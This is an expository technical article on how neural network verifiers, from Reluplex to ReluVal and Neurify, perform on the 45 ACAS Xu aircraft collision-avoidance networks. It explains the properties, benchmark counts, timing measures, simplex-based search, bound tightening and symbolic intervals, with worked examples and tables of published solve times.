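# Solve times on the ACAS Xu networks, from Reluplex to GPU branch and bound

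## What is being solved, and what does a solve time measure?

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft to determine whether one, the ownship, should turn away from the other, the intruder. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. That is a lot of memory for certified avionics hardware, so they trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table, which together take up less than 3 megabytes. The imitation is not exact, so a network may give advice that the table would not. Tests on samples cannot rule this out, because even the 1.5 million simulated encounters used in earlier certification work leave gaps between samples.

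*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) used these networks to test a verifier, a program that either proves a statement about every input in a region or finds an input that breaks it. Other researchers have published solve times for their own verifiers on the same 45 networks for nearly a decade. One of the proofs in 2017 took more than two days, whereas the annual competition for verifiers now allows about two minutes per problem.

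### Networks and properties

Seven variables describe an encounter, and two of them only select the network. One is the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which the developers limited to nine values between 0 and 100 seconds. The other is the previous advisory, which has five possible values. Each combination has its own network, which makes 45, and N1,7 is the network for the first advisory and the seventh time value. The remaining five variables are the inputs of every network: the distance ρ to the intruder in feet, the angle θ to the intruder measured from the ownship's heading, the intruder's heading ψ relative to the ownship's (both angles in radians), and the two aircraft's speeds in feet per second.

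Each network has five outputs, one score for each possible advisory: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons each, 300 in all, and about 13,000 weights and constants. Every hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant, and applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU) function, max(0, x), which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

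A property restricts the outputs over a box of inputs. Katz and colleagues wrote ten of them, and property 3 is an easy one to read. If the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the ownship, the score for clear of conflict must not be the lowest. The box is

- 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800
- −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06
- ψ ≥ 3.10
- ownship speed ≥ 980
- intruder speed ≥ 960

Where a range has no stated upper bound, the input's general limit applies, which is π for angles and 1,200 feet per second for speeds. At every point in this five-dimensional box, at least one of the four turning advisories must score lower than clear of conflict.

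The verifier searches for a point where this fails, called a counterexample. It answers SAT if it finds one and UNSAT if none exists. The labels are short for "satisfiable" and "unsatisfiable", terms from logic, and are easy to misread because UNSAT means that the property holds. An instance is one network paired with one property and, in competitions, a time limit.

### Why the ReLUs make it hard

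A neuron is stable if the input to its ReLU keeps the same sign throughout the box, and unstable if that input is positive at some points and negative at others. If every neuron were stable, the network would compute a single linear formula plus a constant over the box, and an ordinary linear program could check the property quickly. Unstable neurons make the network follow different linear formulas in different parts of the box.

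*Learning to Split* (2025) points out that N unstable neurons have up to 2^N combinations of on and off. For 300 neurons that is about 2 × 10^90, but far fewer occur in practice. In *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020) built nnenum, a verifier that goes through the combinations that occur, one at a time. On property 2 and network N4,2 it went through 484,555. The number is this small partly because each of the 50 neurons in the first hidden layer switches along a flat boundary in the five-dimensional input space. Fifty flat boundaries can cut that space into at most 2,369,936 pieces, far fewer than the 2^50 (about 10^15) conceivable combinations of 50 neurons.

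The number of unstable neurons affects how hard a problem is, separately from the size of the network. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes Relusplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen that makes some of a network's stable neurons unstable without changing the function it computes. The tool is meant to make old test problems, including ACAS Xu, hard enough for current verifiers.

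Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete. One half of the proof is short: anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it once. For the other half they translated 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, into networks. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three statements to be true. If q1, q2 and q3 are 1 for true and 0 for false, then

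1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3))

equals 1 when at least one of them is true and 0 when none is, so one ReLU can represent a clause. Adding up the results for n clauses gives n exactly when some assignment satisfies the whole formula. A method that verified all ReLU networks in polynomial time would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time too, and nobody knows whether such a method exists. The theorem concerns networks of every size and shape. It does not fix how long any of these 45 takes, and on fixed networks of 300 neurons better algorithms have had a great deal of room.

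### Bounding and splitting

Most current verifiers compute bounds and split the problem where the bounds are too loose to decide it, rather than listing the combinations (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, 2026).

The bounds rest on a relaxation of the ReLU, which replaces the bent function by straight lines that enclose it. Suppose the input x of a neuron lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it. The graph of the ReLU then runs flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and rises from there to (u, u). The lowest straight line that stays above this graph joins its two ends:

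y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

The lines y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x bound the ReLU from below. For input bounds l = −1 and u = 3, the upper bound is y ≤ 3(x + 1)/4. It is exact at both ends, giving 0 at x = −1 and 3 at x = 3. At x = 0, the relaxation allows any value from 0 to 0.75, although the ReLU gives 0. In general, the error at x = 0 is −ul/(u − l), so it shrinks with the range. Halving l and u to −0.5 and 1.5 halves the error to 0.375. Once either end of the range reaches zero, the neuron is stable and the error is zero.

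The verifier starts from the input box and computes each layer's ranges from those of the layer before, so errors build up with depth. A neuron in the fifth layer may be stable but look unstable because its computed range is wider than the true one. The verifier then has to relax that neuron's ReLU unnecessarily.

Branch and bound turns loose bounds into definite answers. It needs the property in the form of one number, a margin that is positive exactly where the property holds. For property 3 the margin is the clear-of-conflict score minus the lowest of the other four scores. The verifier keeps a list of regions, which at first contains only the whole box, and repeats these steps:

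1. Take a region from the list and compute a lower bound on the margin over it.
2. If the bound is above zero, the property holds throughout the region, which needs no more work.
3. If not, run the real network on a point of the region. If the margin there is zero or less, stop and report SAT with that point as the counterexample.
4. If neither test settles the matter, split the region in two and put both parts on the list.

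When the list is empty, the answer is UNSAT. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) described earlier verifiers as instances of this scheme. They differ in how they compute the bound, how they look for counterexamples, and where they split.

A network with a single hidden neuron illustrates the steps. Suppose its output is max(0, x) − x/2 for an input x between −1 and 3, and the claim is that the output stays above −0.1. The claim is true, since the lowest output is 0, at x = 0. A verifier that uses only the line y ≥ x as its lower bound for the ReLU gets x/2 as a lower bound for the output. At x = −1 that is −0.5, which is too low to prove the claim. The verifier can then split on the neuron. The output is −x/2 where the neuron is inactive (x ≤ 0) and x/2 where it is active (x ≥ 0). Neither falls below 0, so one split completes the proof. Halving the input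 range takes two splits instead of one in this case. The first, at x = 1, proves the claim for inputs from 1 to 3, where the neuron is stable. The bound for inputs from −1 to 1 is still −0.5, so that part needs a second split at x = 0, which happens to be where the ReLU bends.

On ACAS Xu, it is less obvious which kind of split is better. Input splitting has only five inputs to choose from, and halving each once produces 32 smaller boxes. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) stresses that a smaller input box also tightens the ranges in every layer, whereas fixing one neuron may do nothing for the layers before it. However, halving each input ten times would give 2^50 boxes if the verifier needed all of them, so the solve time depends heavily on how early the bounds become good enough to drop a region. ReLU splitting has up to 300 neurons to choose from,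 and each split completely removes one neuron's relaxation error. It becomes the better option as the number of inputs grows. A small colour image from the CIFAR-100 collection has 3,072 input values, and no verifier can halve each of those even once. *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019) therefore treats ReLU splitting as the more effective choice for large networks.

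The choice of splitting method also affects whether a verifier is complete. A verifier is sound if it never reports that a false property is true, and complete if it reaches an answer on every instance when given enough time. Bounding without splitting is sound but incomplete, because it often ends in "unknown". ReLU splitting makes it complete, since there are at most 300 neurons to fix, provided that the verifier then solves the remaining linear problem exactly. With input splitting, the bounds approach the true values as the boxes shrink, so the search ends whenever the smallest margin in the original box is clearly above or below zero, but it can go on forever if that margin is exactly zero.

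These guarantees hold for exact arithmetic, which fast programs do not use. Katz and colleagues proved their procedure sound and complete, but they implemented it in floating-point arithmetic for speed and state that their safeguards against rounding errors do not guarantee soundness. Bak and colleagues do not account for rounding errors. A SAT answer is easier to trust because anyone can run the network on the counterexample. However, that run also uses floating-point arithmetic, so a point very close to the boundary can count as a violation under one piece of software and not under another, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

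Published answers differ. Katz and colleagues tested property 2 on 36 networks and reported one proof and 35 counterexamples. For the same networks, Bak and colleagues reported two proofs, on N3,3 and N4,2, and 34 counterexamples. If both teams encoded the property in the same way, at least one of the answers is wrong.

### Which instances count as "the ACAS Xu benchmark"

The ACAS Xu benchmark uses a fixed set of networks, but which properties are checked on which networks has changed. Papers still refer to the benchmark as if it were one fixed set of problems.

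| Set | Property 1 | Property 2 | Property 3 | Property 4 | Properties 5–10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues | 45 | 36 | 42 | 42 | 6 | 171 |
| Bak and colleagues, main set | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | – | 180 |
| Kaulen and colleagues | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 6 | 186 |

Katz and colleagues defined property 2 only for networks whose previous advisory was not "clear of conflict", which excludes nine of the 45. They also left N1,7, N1,8 and N1,9 out of properties 3 and 4. The same team later checked the first four properties on all 45 networks, and Bak and colleagues followed that practice. VNN-COMP, the annual competition on which Kaulen and colleagues report, uses those 180 instances and adds properties 5 to 10, each on a single network, for a total of 186.

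The set of 180 drops the six pairs under properties 5 to 10 from the 171 of Katz and colleagues and adds 15 under properties 2, 3 and 4. In the results of Bak and colleagues, 11 of the 15 added pairs are SAT. Six of those, the ones under properties 3 and 4, took nnenum 0.8 seconds each, mostly startup time, so a tool can solve six more instances without doing anything difficult. The step from 180 to 186 includes property 7, which is much harder for nnenum. Property 7 covers the entire input space, and nnenum needed 5,948 seconds to find a counterexample to it on a 12-thread laptop. The slowest of the 180 took 408 seconds on the same machine.

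Even the count of six depends on convention. The input region of property 6 is two separate boxes, one on either side of the ownship, and Bak and colleagues time them as two problems.

The mix of properties matters as much as the number of instances. Of the 180 instances, 135 are UNSAT and 45 are SAT, and a verifier can finish a SAT instance at once if it happens to guess a counterexample early. Property 1 accounts for a quarter of the set and has an unusually wide margin. It requires the clear-of-conflict score to be at most 1,500, but Bak and colleagues note that on N1,1 the score never reaches 1. A verifier with crude bounds can prove this almost immediately. A verifier that goes through every combination of active and inactive neurons gains nothing from the wide margin, so including property 1 in a comparison favours the verifier that uses bounds.

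### Kinds of time

Time per instance is the duration of one run on one network and one property. Papers do not always report it. Katz and colleagues give only a total for each property, such as 28,156 seconds for the 42 networks of property 3. The average is 670 seconds, but most networks may have taken about that long, or a few may have taken nearly all of the time. Totals also tend to leave out the worst cases, because runs that never finished have no solve time to include.

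Wall-clock time is the time that passes while the program runs, and CPU time is the total time that all processor cores spend working. The two differ when a program runs in parallel. On the instance with 484,555 combinations, nnenum took 655 seconds on one thread of a laptop and about 15 seconds on a server with 48 cores. The wall-clock time fell by a factor of more than 40, but 48 cores busy for 15 seconds use about 720 seconds of CPU time, slightly more than before. The speedup came from the hardware, since the amount of computation stayed about the same. CPU time is also an incomplete measure, because it excludes work done on a graphics processor.

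When a run times out, we learn only that it would have taken longer than the limit. Bak and colleagues allowed ten minutes per instance, so a run through all 180 could take at most 30 hours. The competition allows 116 seconds for each of its 186 instances, which keeps the total just under its six-hour cap. Near the limit, small differences in time determine whether an instance counts as solved. For the instance just mentioned, Bak and colleagues list 597 seconds in their table of single-threaded optimizations and 655 seconds in their experiment on parallel runs, both on the laptop. With a limit of 600 seconds, only the first run would count as solved.

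On the instances that are solved fastest, start-up overhead makes up most of the solve time. Each run of nnenum spends about 0.6 seconds loading Python before verification starts. Neurify, a verifier written in C++, can finish 80 of the instances in less time than that. The ratio of two tools' times on such instances mostly reflects how quickly they start. The competition measures each tool's overhead on trivial networks and adjusts the time limits to match, but the times printed in papers usually include the overhead.

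## Why did Reluplex take hours or days?

Reluplex ran for about ten days in total on the 166 ACAS Xu instances that it solved. It looks for a counterexample by adjusting several hundred variables until they satisfy every constraint. When it gets stuck, it splits the problem into two cases, one where a chosen neuron is active and one where it is inactive. Property 1 took an average of about 37,000 splits per network, at roughly a quarter of a second each.

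These times were still a big advance in 2017. According to Katz and colleagues, earlier verifiers could only handle very small neural networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

### The simplex method

Reluplex stands for "ReLU with simplex". Simplex is a standard method for solving linear constraints. Reluplex uses only the first phase of simplex, which looks for values that satisfy linear equations and keep every variable between its lower and upper bounds.

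Simplex keeps the equations in a table called the tableau. Each row gives one variable as a weighted sum of others, for example

p = 2q − r

Variables on the left are basic, and those on the right are non-basic. The program can change a non-basic variable directly, and the basic variables change with it. For example, if q goes up by 1, p goes up by 2. The equations therefore always hold, and the only possible error is a variable outside its bounds.

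If a non-basic variable is out of bounds, the program moves it back. If a basic variable such as p is out of bounds, the program first has to make it non-basic. It picks a variable from p's row that still has room to move in the right direction, say r, and swaps the two, which is called a pivot. The row becomes r = 2q − p, and the program substitutes this expression for r in every other row that contains it. It can now set p to a permitted value. That may push r or another variable out of bounds, so the program repeats the procedure.

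The search ends with a solution if all variables are within their bounds. It also ends if a basic variable is too low (or too high) even though every other variable in its row is already at the bound that helps it most. No assignment can then satisfy that row, so the constraints have no solution.

### Two variables for each ReLU

The weighted sums in a network are linear equations, so they fit into a simplex tableau, but the ReLUs do not. A solver could split each ReLU into two linear cases and run simplex on every combination, but Katz and colleagues note that there are too many combinations for this to be practical except on very small networks.

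Reluplex represents each hidden neuron by two variables. The backward variable b is the weighted sum that enters the ReLU, and the forward variable f is the value the neuron passes on. The tableau does not include the rule f = max(0, b), so simplex can give b and f values that violate it, as long as f is not negative. Plain simplex already allows variables to be temporarily out of bounds, and Reluplex also allows temporary violations of the ReLU rule.

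The search goes as follows:

1. Pivot and update until every variable is within its bounds. If that is impossible, the current case contains no counterexample.
2. Check all the pairs. If f = max(0, b) holds for each of them, the input variables form a counterexample, and the answer is SAT.
3. Otherwise, choose a pair that breaks the rule and repair it, either by setting f to max(0, b) or by setting b to f. If both variables are basic, pivot one of them first.
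4. Return to step 1, since the repair may have pushed other variables out of bounds.

Repairing one pair can break another, so this loop might never end. Reluplex therefore counts how often it has repaired each pair and splits the pair into two cases when the count reaches 5, a threshold Katz and colleagues chose by experiment. In the active case, b is at least 0 and f equals b, and in the inactive case, b is at most 0 and f is 0. Both cases are linear, so the pair needs no more repairs after the split.

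The limit on repairs also guarantees that the search ends. Known pivoting rules can ensure that each simplex run stops after finitely many steps, each pair allows only a fixed number of repairs before a split, and no branch can contain more than 300 splits. Ideally, most pairs never reach the limit, so Reluplex splits only on neurons whose pairs need repeated repairs.

### An example without a split

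Katz and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on a network with one input x, two hidden neurons and one output y. The first neuron receives x, the second receives −x, and the output is the sum of the two neurons, so the network computes the absolute value of x. The procedure must find an input between 0 and 1 whose output is between 0.5 and 1. Any x from 0.5 to 1 satisfies this query.

The tableau starts with three rows:

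- s1 = b1 − x
- s2 = b2 + x
- s3 = y − f1 − f2

The variables s1, s2 and s3 only express the equations. Their lower and upper bounds are both 0, so when they are within bounds, b1 equals x, b2 equals −x and y equals f1 + f2. All variables start at 0.

| Step | y | f1 | b1 | x | b2 | f2 | s1 | s2 | s3 | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
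| Set y to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | s3 is not 0 |
| Swap s3 with f1, set s3 to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | f1 is not max(0, b1) |
| Repair: set b1 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | s1 is not 0 |
| Swap s1 with x, set s1 to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | s2 is not 0 |
| Swap s2 with b2, set s2 to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | nothing |

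The search starts from the target output and works back to an input of 0.5 that produces it. It takes three pivots, one repair and no splits. A program that split both ReLUs at the start would have had to solve up to four linear problems.

The query is easier, though, because it has a solution, and Reluplex can answer SAT as soon as one sequence of repairs finds it. To answer UNSAT, which means the property holds, Reluplex has to reach a contradiction in every case. Most of the ACAS Xu properties do hold, so most of the work is of this harder kind.

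### Fewer splits and cheaper pivots

Bound tightening was the most useful addition. Each row of the tableau limits its basic variable. For example, if p = 2q − r, with q between 0 and 1 and r between −1 and 3, then p lies between −3 and 3. The lower limit is calculated from the lower bounds of the variables with positive coefficients and the upper bounds of those with negative ones, and the upper limit does the reverse. If the result is narrower than the stored bounds for p, the program keeps it and can use it to tighten the bounds of other variables.

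Tightening bounds can settle a ReLU without a split. The neuron is active if b can only be positive and inactive if b can only be negative. In the example network, x lies between 0 and 1, so b1 also lies between 0 and 1 and b2 lies between −1 and 0. Neither changes sign, so both ReLUs become linear before any repair. Tightening can also prove that there is no solution. For example, a query might require the output y to be at least 2. Since f1 is at most 1 and f2 must be 0, y is at most 1. Its upper bound is then below its lower bound, so the answer is UNSAT.

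Ordinary simplex programs tighten bounds sparingly because it takes time, but in Reluplex each ReLU that tightening settles can save a split and everything below it. Katz and colleagues tightened the bounds of one variable after every pivot and went through all the rows once every few thousand pivots. They often found that after they had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, tightening settled the rest. For an ACAS Xu network, that means about 30 splits on a branch instead of 300. Thirty splits can still produce about a billion branches, so Reluplex also needs many of them to end early.

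Conflict analysis reduces the number of branches Reluplex has to search. When a variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound, the current branch contains no counterexample, and Reluplex goes back to try another. Suppose it finds this contradiction after eight nested splits, but the fifth split had already caused it. If Reluplex reversed only the eighth split, it would reach the same contradiction, and would reach it again after reversing the seventh and the sixth. Reluplex tracks which splits a contradiction depends on, so it can undo the last three at once and skip their other halves.

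The remaining measure makes each pivot faster. Many logic solvers calculate with exact fractions, whose numerators and denominators can become very long. Katz and colleagues say exact arithmetic is at least ten times slower than floating-point arithmetic, and a large network can require millions of pivots. They chose floating-point numbers and accepted the risk of rounding errors. After every 5,000 pivots, the program checked the current values against the original equations. If the accumulated error was above 10^-6, it rebuilt the tableau from the original one. Most runs needed at most two rebuilds.

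Katz and colleagues also describe a shortcut for neurons that are almost stable. If b can fall only slightly below zero, the program can ignore the negative part of the range and treat the neuron as active. Any counterexample it finds this way is genuine, but if it finds none, there may still be one in the part it ignored.

### The test against general-purpose solvers

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with five existing programs. CVC4, Z3, Yices and MathSat are SMT solvers, which decide logical formulas that contain arithmetic. Gurobi is a commercial optimizer for linear and mixed-integer problems. The test used two arbitrarily chosen ACAS Xu networks and eight simple queries, each about whether a certain output can reach a certain value. Each program had four hours per query. The table gives times in seconds, with a dash where the program did not solve the query.

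| Solver | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 93 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Gurobi | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | – | – | – | – | 3 |
| Yices | 1 | 37 | – | – | – | – | – | – | 2 |
| MathSat | 2,040 | 9,780 | – | – | – | – | – | – | 2 |
| CVC4 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| Z3 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0 |

Reluplex solved all eight queries in 137 seconds. Gurobi was faster on the first three and Yices on the first, but all the solvers except Reluplex failed on most of the set. Katz and colleagues attribute the SMT solvers' poor results to exact arithmetic and the lack of direct support for ReLUs. These solvers received each ReLU as an if-then-else statement and had to work through the cases.

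In the logs, Gurobi finished quickly whenever it could avoid splitting into cases and ran out of time whenever it had to split. The way Katz and colleagues encoded the ReLUs probably contributed to this. They gave each neuron a pair of on/off variables and a very large constant M, with constraints such as f ≤ M × on. Gurobi normally discards cases by first solving an easier version of the problem in which "on" may be a fraction. If M is a million and "on" is one half, f can be anything up to 500,000, whatever b is, so the easier version rules out almost nothing. A constant taken from the neuron's actual bounds would have limited f much more tightly.

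All eight queries are also satisfiable, so the test measures how quickly each program finds a satisfying input, a task well suited to repairs. The comparison leaves out proofs, which took up most of Reluplex's time on the real properties.

### The ACAS Xu times

The main experiment covered ten properties on 171 instances. Katz and colleagues report the total time and number of splits for each property. The two columns of averages below are calculated from those totals.

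| Property | Result | Instances | Total time (s) | Mean per instance | Splits | Seconds per split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | UNSAT | 41 | 394,517 | 2 h 40 min | 1,522,384 | 0.26 |
| 1 | timeout | 4 | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | UNSAT | 1 | 463 | 8 min | 88,388 | 0.005 |
| 2 | SAT | 35 | 82,419 | 39 min | 284,515 | 0.29 |
| 3 | UNSAT | 42 | 28,156 | 11 min | 52,080 | 0.54 |
| 4 | UNSAT | 42 | 12,475 | 5 min | 23,940 | 0.52 |
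| 5 | UNSAT | 1 | 19,355 | 5 h 23 min | 58,914 | 0.33 |
| 6 | UNSAT | 1 | 180,288 | 50 h 5 min | 548,496 | 0.33 |
| 7 | timeout | 1 | – | – | – | – |
| 8 | SAT | 1 | 40,102 | 11 h 8 min | 116,697 | 0.34 |
| 9 | UNSAT | 1 | 99,634 | 27 h 41 min | 227,002 | 0.44 |
| 10 | UNSAT | 1 | 19,944 | 5 h 32 min | 88,520 | 0.23 |
| All solved | | 166 | 877,353 | 1 h 28 min | 3,010,936 | 0.29 |

The total of 877,353 seconds, a little over ten days, excludes the five timeouts. Katz and colleagues do not state the time limit or the hardware for this experiment. The limit must have been well above the four hours of the first test, so the timeouts may have added days.

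Reluplex's solve time is spread very unevenly across the properties. Properties 3 and 4 make up half of the solved instances but less than 5% of the time. Property 1 accounts for 45% of the time, and the five solved instances under properties 5 to 10 account for another 41%. "Hours or days" therefore fairly describes the solve times for properties 1, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10, but Reluplex needed minutes on average for properties 3 and 4.

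### Where the time went

Katz and colleagues do not report how many pivots each run took, but the split counts explain most of the differences in solve time between properties. The time per split stays between 0.23 and 0.54 seconds in every row except one. The number of splits per network varies far more, from 570 for property 4 to 1,240 for property 3 and 37,131 for property 1. Property 1 needed 30 times as many splits per network as property 3, but each split took about half as long, so each network took about 14 times as long.

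The single proof under property 2 is the exception, with 88,388 splits in 463 seconds, or about 190 per second, compared with two to four per second in the other runs. Either nearly all of its branches ended immediately, or the split count or the time is wrong. The result itself is also in doubt because Bak and colleagues reported different counts.

The size of the tableau helps to explain the quarter of a second, which is a long time for a computer. The tableau has a row for each of an ACAS Xu network's 305 weighted sums, one per hidden neuron and output. The rows use 610 other variables: 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 2 for each of the 300 hidden neurons. That makes about 186,000 entries. Most are zero at first, since the network has only about 13,000 weights, but each pivot substitutes one row into others and makes more of them nonzero. One pivot on a full tableau can take as much arithmetic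 as running the network 14 times. Reluplex may need many pivots between two splits, because every repair can push other variables out of bounds, and it also spends time tightening the bounds.

Reluplex avoided nearly all of the conceivable cases. For property 1, the deepest chain of nested splits was 47 on average. A complete tree of that depth would have more than 10^14 branches, but Reluplex needed only about 37,000 splits per network. For the other properties, the average maximum depth ranged from 21 to 69, far below the 300 ReLUs in each network. Bound tightening and conflict analysis were evidently effective, but tens of thousands of cases remained, and each one required more work on a large tableau.

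Some properties left many more cases than others partly because their input boxes are larger. Property 1 allows every angle and heading, and its box has about 8,000 times the volume of property 3's. In a larger box, more neurons can change sign and the initial bounds are wider.

Katz and colleagues also ran a series of tests in which only the size of the box changed. They picked one ACAS Xu network and five arbitrary input points, and asked whether the network gives the same advisory everywhere within a distance δ of each point, measured separately for each input. For three of the points the answer was yes at every δ. These are the times in seconds:

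| δ | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.025 | 57 | 53 | 221 |
| 0.05 | 285 | 99 | 1,331 |
| 0.075 | 1,167 | 436 | 4,344 |
| 0.1 | 5,880 | 863 | 14,560 |

Making the box ten times as wide in each direction multiplied the time by between about 900 and 2,400.

For the other two points, Reluplex found a nearby input with a different advisory once δ reached 0.05, and the times for these successful searches follow no such pattern. At point 4 it took 1,168 seconds for δ = 0.05 but only 2 seconds for δ = 0.1. A larger box contains all the counterexamples of a smaller one and usually more, so the search may find one sooner. There is a similar contrast in the main experiment, where properties 1 and 2 use the same input box, but the SAT instances of property 2 took 39 minutes on average and the proofs of property 1 took 2 hours and 40 minutes.

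The wording of properties 5, 6, 9 and 10 also makes them slow. Property 9 requires strong left to have the lowest score. It fails if any of the other four scores is lower, so a proof has to exclude four possibilities. Property 6 requires the same of clear of conflict, but over two separate boxes, which gives eight possibilities. Its 50 hours come to a little over six hours per possibility, and property 9's 28 hours to just under seven. Property 3 is simpler in this respect because a counterexample must have clear of conflict below all four other scores at once, which a single list of constraints can express.

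Property 7 combines a very large input box with a requirement of this kind, since it fails if either strong turn has the lowest score anywhere in the box. Reluplex timed out before its repairs led to a counterexample. Bak and colleagues later found one.

The times for property 1 are the most surprising. Reluplex took hours on average and failed on four networks, despite the property's wide margin. The published rules suggest that this is because Reluplex lacks the sloping upper line that later verifiers include in their relaxation to limit f according to the value of b. Until tightening or a split settles a neuron, simplex can set f to any value within its bounds, even where b is negative and f should be 0. It can therefore reach a very high clear-of-conflict score with values that no real input produces, and Reluplex has to eliminate these false solutions through repairs and splits.

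Tightening reduces the number of splits, but it works on one row at a time and assumes that every variable in the row can be at its worst value simultaneously. Often no input to the network produces all of those values together, because the neurons in a layer all depend on the same five input variables. The calculated ranges are then too wide, and Reluplex may split on neurons that are actually stable.

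## How did ReluVal and Neurify cut the time by splitting the inputs?

Reluplex tightened its bounds one row at a time, so the same input could have one value in one neuron and a different value in the next. In 2018 a group at Columbia University published two verifiers that track the inputs through the whole network and split the input box wherever the bounds are still too loose. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) introduced ReluVal, and *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) introduced its successor, Neurify. On property 1, which had taken Reluplex hours per network, ReluVal took about five minutes on average and Neurify about ten seconds.

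### The dependency problem

The simplest way to bound a network's output is interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of numbers, as Reluplex does when it tightens a row's bounds. Applying it layer by layer gives a range that is certain to contain every possible output, but that range is often much too wide.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a tiny network. Its inputs are the distance x to an intruder, between 4 and 6, and the intruder's approach angle y, between 1 and 5. One hidden neuron computes 2x + 3y and the other computes x + y. The output is the first minus the second. It stands for a steering angle, which must be at most 20.

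| Method | 2x + 3y | x + y | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals, whole box | 11 to 27 | 5 to 11 | 0 to 22 |
| Plain intervals, y from 1 to 3 | 11 to 21 | 5 to 9 | 2 to 16 |
| Plain intervals, y from 3 to 5 | 17 to 27 | 7 to 11 | 6 to 20 |
| Symbolic intervals, whole box | 2x + 3y | x + y | x + 2y, so 6 to 16 |

Plain interval arithmetic subtracts 5 from 27 to get an upper limit of 22. However, the first neuron reaches 27 only at x = 6 and y = 5, and the second falls to 5 only at x = 4 and y = 1, so no input does both. Interval arithmetic treats two quantities as independent even when they depend on the same input, which is called the dependency problem.

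Splitting the range of y in half narrows the computed output range to between 2 and 20, which is just enough to prove the claim. Keeping the formulas works better in this case. The program subtracts x + y from 2x + 3y before it puts in any numbers, and the result, x + 2y, lies between 6 and 16. That range is exact because both neurons are active throughout the box. ReluVal combines the two methods.

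### Bounds as formulas

For every neuron, ReluVal keeps a symbolic interval, a pair of linear expressions in the network inputs that bound the neuron's value from below and above. In the first layer, both expressions are the neuron's weighted sum. In later layers, the upper expression is a weighted sum of the previous layer's expressions, using the upper ones where the weight is positive and the lower ones where it is negative. The lower expression does the reverse. Terms with the same input add up or cancel.

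ReluVal finds the largest value of an expression by setting each input with a positive coefficient to the top of its range and each input with a negative coefficient to the bottom. Each input occurs only once in the expression, so it cannot have two values at once.

These calculations are fast on ACAS Xu because an expression in five inputs has only five coefficients and a constant. Propagating both expressions through the network takes about 12 times as much arithmetic as running the network once, which is roughly as much as one Reluplex pivot on a full tableau.

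The ReLUs are harder to handle. A survey, *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), sets out ReluVal's rules for them:

- If the upper expression cannot be positive, the neuron is inactive and both expressions become 0.
- If the lower expression cannot be negative, the neuron is active and both expressions stay as they are.
- In all other cases, the lower expression becomes 0. The upper expression stays if it cannot be negative. If it can, ReluVal replaces it with a single number, its largest value over the box.

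The last replacement, which Wang and colleagues call concretization, is sound but discards all information about how the neuron depends on the inputs. The earlier one-neuron network outputs max(0, x) − x/2 for x between −1 and 3, so its true output lies between 0 and 1.5. ReluVal replaces the ReLU with the range from 0 to 3, which loses the fact that the ReLU is large only when x is large. Its upper bound for the output is then 3 − x/2, which is 3.5 at x = −1, and its lower bound is −x/2, which is −1.5 at x = 3.

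Even so, Wang and colleagues report that symbolic intervals remove 85.67% of the output-range error of plain interval arithmetic. Symbolic intervals work best on small boxes, where most neurons are stable and their expressions pass through unchanged.

### Splitting the box

Wang and colleagues prove that splitting can make the bounds as tight as necessary. Their proof uses Lipschitz continuity, which here means that the output range is at most L times as wide as the input box, for some fixed number L. A ReLU never widens a range, and a layer of weights widens it by at most a fixed factor, so every finite network has such an L. If the program cuts each input range into N equal parts and combines the resulting output ranges, the combined range is too wide by at most

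2L × (width of the box) / N

The error therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/N. In the steering example with plain intervals, cutting each input into N parts gives an upper limit of 16 + 6/N, which is 22 without a split, 19 for N = 2 and 17.5 for N = 4.

With five inputs, however, the number of boxes grows as N^5. ReluVal avoids most of this work by using branch and bound, splitting one input at a time.

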